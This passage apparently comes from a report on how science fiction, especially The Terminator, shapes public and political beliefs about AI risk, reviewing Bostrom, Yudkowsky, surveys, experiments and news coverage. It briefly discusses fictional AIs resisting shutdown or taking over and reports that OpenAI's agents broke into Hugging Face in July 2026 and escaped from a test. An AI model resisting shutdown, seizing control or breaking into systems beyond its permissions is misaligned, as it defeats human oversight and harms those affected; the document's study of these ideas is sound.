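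*Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019), a symposium on the theory, includes some doubts about it. David Sylvan objected that politicians may have read Clancy because they already agreed with him. Reagan illustrates the difficulty, since in 1983, three years before the novel came out, he had already spoken publicly of his hope to see nuclear weapons abolished. Valerie Hudson added that people know many stories that contradict one another, so it is hard to trace a decision to any one of them. She also observed that a reference helps persuade colleagues only if they recognise it. The Terminator is more widely recognised than most fictional characters.

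Daniel and Musgrave replied that they had chosen senior politicians as a hard case, because sceptics would least expect fiction to influence them. This answers the complaint that they had picked easy examples, but not Sylvan's point about who reads Clancy. The two also suggested experiments to develop the theory. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, who tested a related idea on attitudes to autonomous weapons, reported in Good Authority that they found an effect only among people very familiar with science fiction.

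The term "synthetic experience" also refers to the combined result of several mental processes, including absorption. Evidence that politicians reason from novels supports the general idea but does not show which process is responsible.

### Good-story bias

Writers on AI risk have focused more on the mistakes in reasoning that stories lead to than on how stories affect people. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes one such mistake, good-story bias. If films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, Bostrom wrote, we should suspect ourselves of overestimating the likelihood of futures that make good stories, because we have encountered them before.

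Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would not be much fun to watch. One of the disasters on his own list would not be much fun to watch either, because it gives heroes nothing to do. In it, a superintelligent machine, much like the paperclip maker, turns the whole solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem.

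Bostrom's remedy was to give more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. For AI, that would mean taking a robot war less seriously and a quick or unnoticed loss of control more seriously. He thought this might even raise the estimate of total risk, since the disasters that film-makers ignore could outweigh those they exaggerate.

The argument depends on its opening supposition, which Bostrom did not test. He called the psychology of risk perception "active but rather messy" and warned against assuming that biases about personal risks also apply to human extinction. He also did not say how large his proposed correction should be. A scenario's dullness may be a reason to reconsider it, but it is not evidence that the scenario will happen.

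### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky complains that people use films as if they were historical cases. He reports that when he asked people to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they would answer, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in The Terminator?" They sounded to him as if they were citing a war that had happened, not on Earth, but on another planet from which we might learn something about our own. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for writing fiction. It traces the term to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003.

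Yudkowsky was once discussing whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent when someone mentioned Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who had the most advanced technology but did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was using events in a novel to defend a claim about real technology. He could reasonably have said that Vinge chose to write the character that way, and that this choice was weak evidence of what Vinge expected.

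Stories can distort expectations partly because a novelist cannot write "I don't know". Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an ordinary crowbar with 20 per cent. A real story has to settle on one weapon, the colour of the walls and every character's opinions. The audience then remembers all these choices under a single title, such as *The Matrix*, and argues about whether "it" will happen.

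Yudkowsky thinks most of the damage is done by this point. He measures evidence in bits, each of which roughly halves the possibilities. In his illustration, establishing that AIs will keep people in capsules takes about 100 bits. Someone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped the first 98, which should be needed to single out the idea as worth discussing. The question also directs attention to who would win a war between people and machines, so nobody asks what other kinds of artificial mind are possible or how much depends on the way people build them.

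Yudkowsky's evidence that people treat fictional events as observations comes mostly from his own conversations. As further support, he claimed that glimpsing a single word can strongly affect people's probability estimates. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce some well-known experiments of that type, so the claim now looks overconfident. His logical point that fictional events are not observations holds regardless of how many people are tempted to treat them that way.

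### How much evidence a film provides

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this point exact. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The numbers in the following example are invented.

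Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will one day attack humanity. She then learns that a studio has made a film about such an attack. Studios make films they expect to sell, so she thinks there was a 90 per cent chance of this film being made whether or not the danger is real. Because the film is equally likely in both cases, it gives her no evidence about the danger, and her estimate should stay at 5 per cent.

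The ratio might not be exactly 1, because a real danger could worry scientists, whose worries might inspire a screenwriter. If the film had a 90 per cent chance of being made in a dangerous world and an 80 per cent chance in a safe one, the ratio would be 1.125 and her estimate would rise to about 5.6 per cent. If she instead left the cinema believing the chance was 20 per cent, she would be treating the film as nearly five times more likely to be made in a dangerous world than in a safe one. The known origins of *The Terminator*, including a fever dream and a small budget, give little reason for a ratio that high.

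### Why a detailed story feels likely

A plot can also seem more probable than it is because each event leads naturally to the next. In a five-step story, for example, an army might put an AI in charge of its missiles, the AI acquires a goal that its operators did not intend, the operators try to switch it off, it fires the missiles to stop them, and it then builds robots to hunt the survivors. If each step has a 60 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones have happened (another invented figure), a viewer could find every step more likely than not, but the chance of the whole story is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent.

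A specific story about AI causing a catastrophe can't be more probable than the general claim that AI will cause one, because the story is only one way it could happen. Yet the story may well feel more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although they were judging a more specific event. The invasion gave them a reason for the break in relations, and a two-hour film about rogue AI gives viewers many such reasons for a catastrophe.

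This multiplication can make a danger look unlikely if someone divides the danger into enough steps and ignores the other routes to the same result. The 8 per cent applies to this plot and is a poor guide to the total risk from AI.

### When a story should change a mind

A story can still change someone's mind for a good reason. The viewer in the Bayes' rule example already had an opinion about an AI attack, but many people have never considered the possibility and so cannot assign it a sensible probability. A person who assumes that an obedient machine must be safe might watch *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a computer prevents war, as ordered, by taking over the world. That person would be right to reconsider, because the film shows that obedience does not guarantee safety, although it is not evidence that such a takeover will happen.

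Yudkowsky himself thinks that finding the right possibility is usually harder than checking it, so a good suggestion should be valuable whatever its source. He would reply that screenwriters choose possibilities because they are entertaining, and that remembered fictions stop people from thinking up their own. Both points seem right. A viewer can accept the suggestion from *Colossus* and still look for others that studios would not film.

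It helps to ask whether a point still holds without the characters. Omohundro's argument about the chess program does, because it needs no hero or villain. The time machine does not, and Skynet's decision to attack holds only in part. One can argue that a system might treat shutdown as a threat, but Skynet reaches its conclusion so quickly and completely because Cameron wrote it that way.

### "That is only a film"

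People can make the same mistakes in the opposite direction. Suppose the viewer with a 5 per cent estimate decides that AI attacks only happen in films and lowers her estimate to 1 per cent. This would be correct only if the film were about five times as likely to be made if the danger were not real as if it were. She has no more reason to believe this than to believe the reverse. Film-makers also make films about wars and epidemics, which do happen.

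A viewer can make a similar error with the five-step plot by dismissing the missiles because the robots are implausible. An engineer might correctly explain that nobody could build an army of robot hunters after a nuclear war. The chance of the full story then falls from 8 per cent to zero, but on the same invented figures the chance that the first four steps all happen is still about 13 per cent.

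Memory may contribute to this kind of dismissal. If Gander and colleagues are right that people associate some memories directly with the idea of fiction, the association usually keeps them from believing in things like unicorns. But it could also lead someone who first saw rogue AI in a film to treat later reports of it as fiction. Anyone who doubted the news of the Hugging Face attack because it sounded like science fiction would have made this mistake.

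## What surveys and experiments have measured

In the spring of 2020, Nader and colleagues asked 1,222 people in the United States what AI can do and let them choose as many answers as they liked. About half chose "replace human jobs", 19 per cent "take over the world" and 7 per cent "feel emotion". Few other studies of science fiction's influence have asked directly about a takeover. Researchers have more often measured whether people support developing AI, but people can support it and still expect it to end badly.

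Of the 228 people who thought AI could take over the world, at least 141 did not think it could feel emotion, since only 87 people in all thought it could. Most of the 228 evidently did not think machines would have to hate anyone to take over.

### Entertainment as a source of beliefs

Before the survey, Nader and colleagues held focus groups at the University of Texas at Austin with film students, computer science students and staff. They showed clips from *Terminator 2*, explained what Skynet was, and asked whether such an apocalypse was a reasonable worry. Only one participant called doomsday scenarios realistic. That person imagined an AI that is very clever in one way and extremely stupid in another, and accidentally turns the world to ash while trying to optimise some product. This is closer to Bostrom's paperclip maker than to *Terminator 2*. Bias, privacy and surveillance came up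 more often than doomsday. Because all the participants came from one university, the researchers used the discussions mainly to write the survey questions.

In the survey, 560 people said they got information about AI from entertainment, and 572 named the news. The entertainment group was no more likely than other respondents to believe in an AI takeover, although it should have been if films teach people to expect one. People in this group were more likely than other respondents to think that AI could take jobs or run surveillance, but so were people who followed the news.

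Nader and colleagues then compared people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically with people who thought it does not. The percentages below, calculated from their published counts, exclude almost half the sample, who had no clear view on realism. The last two rows also exclude neutral answers about the belief itself.

| Belief | Among those who find portrayals realistic | Among those who find them unrealistic |
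|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

The gap on takeover is only five points and may be due to chance. Nader and colleagues report a p-value of 0.005, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in 200 surveys. The four published counts give a p-value of about 0.19, or nearly one in five. The researchers may have included undecided people in their calculation, but on the published counts the link between realism and takeover is weak.

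The gap on affection is much larger, and the people who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic. That does not fit well with the idea that believing what is on screen makes people afraid. But "entertainment" covers very different films. Some 54 per cent rated the AI in *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his operating system, as realistic, against 35 per cent for the Terminator franchise. Someone thinking of *Her* could reasonably have answered the questions about realism and affection in the same way. People's beliefs could also affect how they judge films, since someone who already expects a takeover will probably find *The Terminator* more plausible.

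A British survey published by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal in 2019 has a similar limitation. It recorded people's reactions to eight common narratives about AI, and Kelley and colleagues report that a strong majority of the eight evoked more concern than excitement. This shows that the narratives worry people who have just read them, but the worry may not have come from stories. A person who had never seen a film might also dislike the idea of machines rising up.

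### Following the same people for six months

A one-time survey cannot separate a film's influence from the viewer's taste. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reduced this problem by surveying a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later.

They began by asking people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 29 per cent mentioned robots. Another 11 per cent named a fictional AI or a work of science fiction. The Terminator or Skynet came up most often, but only 35 people, less than 2 per cent of the sample, named either. About three-quarters of Americans recognised the Terminator in the polls described earlier, so a character can be widely recognised without being the first thing people associate with AI.

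Another 56 people, or 3 per cent, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely than others to name a fictional AI, but no more likely to describe the technology as a danger. The paper prints an odds ratio of 10.02 for naming a fictional AI, which is almost certainly a misprint, because the coefficient beside it corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.3. People who named a fictional AI were about as supportive of real AI as everyone else.

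Brewer and colleagues measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, averaging answers about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. After they adjusted for age, education, politics and other differences, science fiction viewing was not clearly related to support in March or to its change by the autumn. The estimate rules out a large average effect over those months. The results are consistent with anything from a fall of roughly an eighth of a point to a rise of about a quarter for people who watched science fiction almost every day, compared with people who hardly ever watched it.

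The results differed among viewers in ways the average does not show. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted a score of 2.89 for keen science fiction viewers and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among people who ignored such news, viewing made hardly any difference. Talking about technology had the opposite effect. Keen viewers who often discussed it with friends or family had a predicted score of 1.77, against 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that people may find frightening machines more interesting to talk about than helpful ones.

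These combinations make sense if films provide the images and other people help viewers interpret them. But the three combinations the researchers tested added less than 1 per cent to the variation in support that their model explained. The predicted scores also describe people at the extremes of viewing and talking.

The design also could not measure the effect of what people had watched before the study. Anything a person learned from *The Terminator* in 1984 or 1994 was already part of their attitude in March 2020, and the researchers looked only at changes over the next six months. They also did not ask which films and programmes people watched, so someone who spent the summer watching stories about Data and someone who spent it watching stories about Skynet could receive the same viewing score.

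### Enthusiasm and worry in the same viewer

A single score for support may also hide two real effects that cancel each other out. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) avoided this by measuring support and worry separately. In December 2022 they surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions. Compared with people who seldom or never watched science fiction, frequent viewers scored about 0.4 points higher on support for AI art, on a scale from 0 to 4. They also scored about 0.2 points higher on the belief that the programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles.

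In this sample, support for AI art was almost unrelated to worry that it would harm artists. If the same is true of AI in general, the panel study's result for support doesn't show whether science fiction makes people expect more danger. The image generator survey questioned people only once, however, and an interest in new technology could have led them to watch science fiction, try the programs and read about the complaints against them.

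Viewers also seem to favor technologies that fiction shows going badly wrong. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing technology to upload human minds to computers, even though the television series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds imprisoned and tortured. They were also more supportive of making other planets habitable. People who felt immersed in what they watched were more likely to believe that both technologies would arrive.

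That last finding is relevant to the theory of absorption, but the measure was crude. Anyone who watched science fiction less than a few times a month automatically received an immersion score of zero, so a high score partly reflected how often a person watched. Like the survey on image generators, this one cannot show whether the viewing or the enthusiasm came first.

### When people say that films influenced them

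*Shaping Machines in Our Image* (Negi, Negi and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India, in which 67.5 per cent agreed that science fiction films had a significant impact on their views of AI. The abstract calls the films a "primary influence", which is a stronger claim than the students agreed to, since nobody asked them to compare films with lectures, news or their own use of chatbots.

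The students' viewing habits make the answer harder to interpret. About 14 per cent said they never watched science fiction films, and another 37 per cent said they watched only one or two a year. Together these groups make up just over half the sample, so at least 18 per cent of all the students must have reported a significant impact while watching no more than two such films a year. A couple of films could have changed their minds, or they may have been thinking of films they saw as children, but some may have agreed only because the statement sounded reasonable.

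Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) found an even higher figure in *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Of their 121 respondents, 113 (93 per cent) said science fiction had influenced their views of AI at least slightly, although only 16 said it had done so extremely. The researchers advertised the survey on Reddit, including in forums devoted to science fiction and AI, and turned to their own contacts when few people replied. Forty-one respondents had doctorates. People who join a science fiction forum are likely to think science fiction matters, so the result cannot serve as an estimate for the public.

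Even in a larger and more representative sample, viewers could not reliably report how much a film changed their opinion of AI, because they cannot know what they would think if they had never seen it. They may credit a film with an opinion they got from a newspaper, or forget that an assumption came from a film and so report too little influence.

### Experiments with killer robots and Skynet

Experimenters can avoid these problems by choosing at random who sees what. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, whose article in Good Authority summarises research they published in 2018, asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Some people read about "killer robots" and others about "autonomous weapons". Before giving their opinion of the weapons, half the sample also went through a list of popular films and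 series and said which they had seen. The other half saw the list afterwards.

Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. The list of films reminded half the sample of killer robots just before the question, so it was a fair test of the idea that vivid examples sway people because they come easily to mind. The lack of an average effect counts against that idea, at least for this subject. But opposition to the weapons was high whatever the wording, so a frightening phrase may have had few people left to persuade.

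In a survey experiment by Carpenter and Young, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and the difference was greater when they had first gone through a list of science fiction films. Because the order was random, this increase is better evidence of influence than the link between viewing and opinion alone. But it comes from a small part of the sample, and devoted fans differ from other people in more than their taste in films. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words. Carpenter and Young conclude that most opposition reflects legitimate fears about the weapons themselves.

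*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment, which was part of the March 2020 survey that opened the panel study. The researchers gave all 1,936 participants a short definition of AI and varied the accompanying text and pictures. One group read that some people say AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both statements, and a fourth read neither.

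The pictures varied independently of the text. One set showed an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Another showed two friendly-looking household robots, and a third showed a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the murderous AI from a 2015 *Avengers* film. The remaining participants saw no pictures. Everyone then answered the same questions about developing, funding and banning AI.

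People who read the hopeful sentence gave an average score of 2.59 out of 4, and those who read the frightening one gave 2.41, a statistically significant difference. The group that read neither sentence averaged 2.50, which did not differ reliably from either score. The experiment is therefore evidence that hopeful and frightening words lead to different levels of support, but it does not establish that the frightening words alone reduced support.

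The pictures had no significant effect of their own. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron with the frightening sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful one. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known AI well enough to interpret the pictures alone. That explanation is possible for Ultron but less convincing for the Terminator. People may know the Terminator so well that another picture of it has no effect unless they also read a sentence about the end of humanity and take the picture more seriously.

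The survey of AI image generators also included an experiment in which groups of about 200 people saw either a real tweet or no tweet. A tweet from an artist who was "extremely concerned" about the programs lowered support for AI art by 0.28 points compared with seeing no tweet. A tweet calling the images real art raised support by 0.23 points. Both effects were larger than any from the Skynet pictures, perhaps because the tweets gave specific examples and concerned a technology on which few people had settled opinions.

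The artist's tweet had a stronger effect on people who watched more science fiction, as did the list of films in the weapons experiment. The tweet result may be due to chance, because the researchers also checked whether politics and news habits altered the effects of each of the four tweets. With a dozen or more combinations, an occasional striking result is likely. An experiment designed in advance to compare fans with other people would be more convincing evidence that fiction makes some viewers quicker to respond to a real warning.

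### How much a small effect matters

In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, people who read the hopeful sentence were more supportive on average than those who read the frightening one, by 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening one about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the sentences had made no difference.

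Survey researchers usually express the strength of a link as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other. If science fiction viewing and fear of AI had a correlation of 0.1, viewing would account for 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of the differences in fear between people. The other 99 per cent would go with something else, such as age, politics, experience or measurement error.

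Suppose that half the population are heavy viewers and half are worried about AI. A correlation of 0.1, which explains one per cent of the variance, then means that 55 per cent of heavy viewers are worried, against 45 per cent of light viewers. If films caused that gap, they would have changed the minds of many millions of people in a country the size of the United States, even though a person's viewing would be almost useless for guessing whether that person was worried.

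A study needs nearly 400 people for a correlation as weak as 0.1 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and about twice that many to have a good chance of detecting it. Surveys of 121 or 151 people are therefore too small. The larger American surveys can detect a correlation this weak, but a statistically significant link can still be too weak to matter much for any one viewer.

### Almost everyone has already seen the robot

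Random assignment keeps people's taste in films from skewing the comparison, but it doesn't remove the effect of films they have already seen. When Bingaman and colleagues showed some people a Terminator and others nothing, most people in both groups had probably known the Terminator for years. The comparison therefore measured only the effect of a reminder, on top of any effect a lifetime of films had already had. A null result could mean that such films don't affect people's views, or that they had their effect long ago.

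It would be difficult to find people who have never encountered the idea of killer robots. Even the Americans in the 2016 poll who had seen none of the films had presumably encountered it elsewhere. People who have avoided it altogether are likely to be unusual in other ways, so it would be hard to attribute any difference between them and everyone else to films.

The experiments also gave participants a much weaker experience of fiction than watching a series would. All of *The Sarah Connor Chronicles* takes about 23 hours to watch without advertisements, whereas participants in the picture experiment looked at a few still images and answered questions immediately afterwards. They had no time to become absorbed in a story or to forget where an idea came from, two of the main ways psychologists think fiction changes beliefs. Bingaman and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only immediate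 effects and recommend testing videos and repeated exposure.

Researchers could come closer to real viewing conditions by randomly assigning people to watch either several episodes of a series about AI or something equally gripping without AI. They would need to ask viewers afterwards, and again some weeks later, about specific expectations, such as whether an AI would resist being switched off or would need to be conscious to be dangerous. The studies of support for AI do not measure these expectations, so they cannot show whether people picked them up from stories.

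### How many people expect to lose control

Estimates of public fear depend heavily on how researchers ask. In the spring of 2020, 19 per cent of Nader and colleagues' respondents ticked "take over the world" on a list, while only 3 per cent of Brewer and colleagues' respondents mentioned a takeover or the end of the world unprompted. The surveys were only a few weeks apart, so a change in opinion is unlikely to explain the gap. People shown a list tick possibilities they would not have mentioned, and those who say that AI *can* do something do not necessarily expect it to happen.

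*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, cites an American survey in which 12 per cent of respondents feared catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI. It also lists loss of control as one of the public's three main concerns, along with loss of jobs and privacy. But much of the polling it covers is from before 2021, when few people had used a chatbot and AI agents were not on the market.

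*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) surveyed 330 people chosen to match the American population in age, sex, ethnicity and political views. They described their fears and hopes about AI in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes. Reduced employment came up 144 times, irresponsible use by countries or businesses 66 times, misinformation 55 times, and AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times. If nobody raised the same theme twice, about 15 per cent of the participants mentioned uncontrollable AI.

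Participants mentioned AI gaining consciousness, which is what turns Skynet against humanity, only 19 times. They mentioned loss of control much more often, but people can fear that for reasons unrelated to films. Some participants may have pictured a self-aware machine when they wrote about losing control, which a count of themes cannot show.

The surveys asked different questions, so the figures of 3 per cent in 2020 and 15 per cent in 2025 do not show that fear rose. Brewer and colleagues asked for a first thought about AI, and most people gave a word or a short phrase, whereas the later participants were asked specifically for fears. All of these surveys also took place before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anyone asked about loss of control now may be thinking of that attack, so older figures are a poor guide to what people currently expect.

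### Old films and recent worries

In a panel study by Brewer and colleagues, average support for AI among people questioned twice rose slightly, from 2.57 in March 2020 to 2.66 that autumn. *The Terminator* was already 35 years old when the study began. The film can help to explain the general level of fear, but because it had not changed, it cannot on its own explain this rise in support or any more recent rise in concern.

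The replacement of older people by younger ones has probably done little to raise familiarity with the Terminator films. In a 2023 Morning Consult poll, Americans aged 65 and over were nearly as familiar with the films as those under 35. Excluding the older group entirely would have raised overall familiarity by only a few points. Newer films such as *M3GAN* may add to the number of people familiar with stories about rogue AI, but far fewer people know these films.

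An old story could still affect how people respond to new events by influencing what they think those events mean. Someone who has known about Skynet for decades without giving it much thought may take it more seriously after reading that AI agents have escaped from a test. The lowest score in the picture experiment came from pairing Skynet with a warning about the end of humanity, which weakly supports this possibility.

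If the film does play this part, concern after such an event should rise more among people who watch a lot of science fiction than among those who seldom do. Concern about takeover should also rise more than concern about unemployment, which is not the subject of the Terminator films. Questioning the same people before and after, as Brewer and colleagues did, could test both predictions, but their last interviews took place in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Jobs feature prominently in the 2025 list of fears, which suggests that much of people's worry has other sources.

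### Comparisons between countries

Differences between countries are another possible clue, since their audiences grew up with different stories. *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (2019) describes research where people in Western countries tended to see robots as harmful and as a threat to what makes humans special, while people in Japan did not seem to feel this threat. A popular explanation is that Japanese children grew up with friendly robots such as Astro Boy, but Japan also differs from Western countries in its religious traditions, ageing population and long experience of industrial robots, any of which could affect how people feel about machines.

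*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2018 study in which Japanese respondents opposed using AI in bringing up children and in personal care. They may be less troubled than Western audiences by the idea of a robot but still want a human to look after their family. A single ranking of countries by how much their people fear AI would not show this difference.

Hollywood's reach makes it even harder to use countries as a natural experiment. Among the students in Jammu, 48 per cent watched at least three Hollywood science fiction films a year, while 25 per cent watched that many from Bollywood. Negi and colleagues say that *The Terminator* was a favourite among the Hollywood films about AI. Yet the students' concern about AI surpassing human control averaged 2.82 on a scale of 1 to 5, just below the neutral point. They were more concerned about people using AI unethically, at 3.57.

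Among these students, liking *The Terminator* coincided with only moderate worry about losing control of AI. Two-thirds of them were studying computing, which may have made them more confident than other Indians, and no American sample answered the same questions. To isolate the effect of stories, researchers would have to ask the same questions in several countries, record what each person had watched, and check whether viewers and non-viewers differed in the same way in each country.

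## Terminator references in news, politics and military debate

In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The Wall Street Journal's technology blog ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations". "Judgment Day" alluded to Skynet's nuclear attack, but the delegates were discussing drier questions, such as how much control people should keep over the choice of targets. Carpenter lists the headline among her sources in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), a study of science fiction and the campaign against these weapons.

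A journalist covering such a meeting has only a few words in which to interest readers in a subject most of them cannot picture. Referring to a famous film helps because readers already have an image of it. The comparison conveys that a weapon might hunt people on its own, but to readers who know the plot it also suggests that the weapon has a will and that machines and humans are on opposite sides. Researchers call this framing, which means presenting an issue so that some aspects get more attention than others. In this case, the comparison draws attention to the machine and away from the people who design, buy and launch it.

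Someone who has never seen the films may learn from the headline only that robots kill and that a decisive day has come. News reports can therefore spread the image further than the plot. Many critics think journalists make the Terminator comparison constantly. Better Images of AI, a London organisation that commissions alternative pictures, tells people to search online for "AI images" and notice the pattern. It argues that the pictures of robots they will find create unrealistic expectations and hide human responsibility.

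### Pictures in German newspapers

In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025) checked this complaint against six German national newspapers and magazines from across the political spectrum. They found 589 illustrated articles with "artificial intelligence" or its German abbreviation in the headline or subtitle. They then compared what the articles' 818 images showed in 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

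| | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 150 | 668 |
| Objects identified in them | 219 | 1,009 |
| Humans, as a share of objects | 44% | 45% |
| Robots, as a share of objects | 16% | 7% |
| Computers, as a share of objects | 9% | 13% |
| Images presented with a risk of AI | 26% | 39% |

Most of the humans were the subjects of the articles, such as scientists, managers and artists. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that robots became less common because journalists stopped imagining AI as a walking machine after they encountered ChatGPT.

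The table shows shares of objects, and an image can contain several objects. The 67 robots in the later period appeared in at most one image in ten. The 35 or so robots in 2019 could have appeared in almost one image in four, so the complaint had more basis then. But the number of images more than quadrupled, so the six titles printed nearly twice as many robots in the later period, even though robots made up a smaller part of the coverage. A regular reader could therefore have had the impression of seeing more and more robots.

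Almost all the later robots looked human, but the researchers did not count Terminators separately or record whether a robot looked threatening. The last row of the table is more informative about fear because it records how often pictures appeared with a mention of risk. This happened more often in the later period, when robots were a smaller share of what the pictures showed, so journalists evidently did not need pictures of robots to write about danger.

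Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also concluded that pictures generally suited the articles. This was a little generous, because they considered robots appropriate for articles on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Engineers do use it in robotics, but developers also use it to train game-playing programs and language models, which have no bodies. However, only about 8 per cent of the objects shown with articles on generative AI, which produces text or images, were robots.

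The results cover printed, upmarket newspapers in one country. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues summarise earlier research, which had mixed results. A 2019 conference paper by Kong found people in 72 per cent of the AI images in The New York Times and 85 per cent of those in China Daily, though pictures of the technology itself typically showed a humanoid robot. Zhai and colleagues used software to sort images from a website that collects AI news, and found that robots were the most common type and increased between 2015 and 2019. They do not name all the news outlets or explain in detail how the software classified the pictures.

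Better Images of AI could be right about search engines even if it is wrong about these newspapers. A search for "AI images" returns pictures of AI in general, and a robot is a convenient symbol for that, but an editor with an article about a particular scientist can print that scientist's photograph.

### Fictional machines in American news

*From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev's 2018 master's thesis at the University of Delaware, found that news items presented AI as social progress more often than as runaway science. She had begun with headlines such as CNN's "Robots: Our New Overlords" and remarked that apprehension seemed to be a common theme. She then took a random tenth of the 632 items from The New York Times, The Washington Post, USA Today and CNN between 2007 and 2017 that had "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening. Of the 64 items sampled, 43 presented AI as social progress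 and 21 as runaway science, with some doing both. The thesis prints 43 out of 64 as 57 per cent, but the correct figure is 67 per cent.

Only nine of the 64 stories, or 14 per cent, mentioned any fictional AI. Obozintsev counted four references to the Terminator films and three to HAL. Because the sample is small, the true share of stories that mention a fictional AI could be from about 8 to 25 per cent.

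The journalists tended to choose a film that matched the machine's appearance or voice. Terminator references typically appeared in stories about autonomous weapons, including a New York Times article of August 2015 which warned that such weapons might turn the planet into a "'Terminator'-like battlefield". HAL came up when a machine sounded or thought like a person, as in a Times article of February 2016 on synthetic voices. Yet the danger in *2001* is that HAL puts its mission before its crew, which a system that never speaks could also do. The Washington Post used *The Matrix* only for a joke about a program that recommends films.

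Fictional machines appeared in five of the 21 stories about runaway science and in four of the other 43. This may be because journalists turn to films to convey danger, but a difference this small could be due to chance. Obozintsev also warns that she and a second reader may have agreed by chance on which stories belonged in the runaway science group.

Both counts contradict the complaint that the Terminator dominates coverage of AI, but they do not rule out that it appears more often in coverage of weapons. Obozintsev and the German researchers each selected articles explicitly about AI, so they would have missed an article about armed drones that did not use the term near the top. The Terminator is most likely to appear in articles of that kind.

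Worry about AI can also grow without The Terminator. In a study cited by Obozintsev, Fast and Horvitz examined 30 years of New York Times coverage of AI. They found that the coverage had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic since 2009, but that fears of losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s.

### The "killer robots" label

Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and five other organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012. The essays in *Campaigner's Kit* (Hunt, 2019), a handbook for the campaign's members, use "killer robots" as another name for fully autonomous weapons. In one of them, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, writes that the positive way to frame the goal is as keeping "meaningful human control" over the use of force. That phrase suits a treaty better than "killer robots", which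 is more suited to posters or the hashtags that the handbook also recommends.

People disagree about who brought the Terminator into this debate. New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* criticizes "endless Terminator tropes" and attributes them to activists. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter attributed most of the science fiction references to the media and independent bloggers. She interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events, so her evidence is better than an outsider's impression. Good Authority's *The Skynet factor* gives a supporting example, a stock photo of attacking Terminators used in coverage of the UN's discussions.

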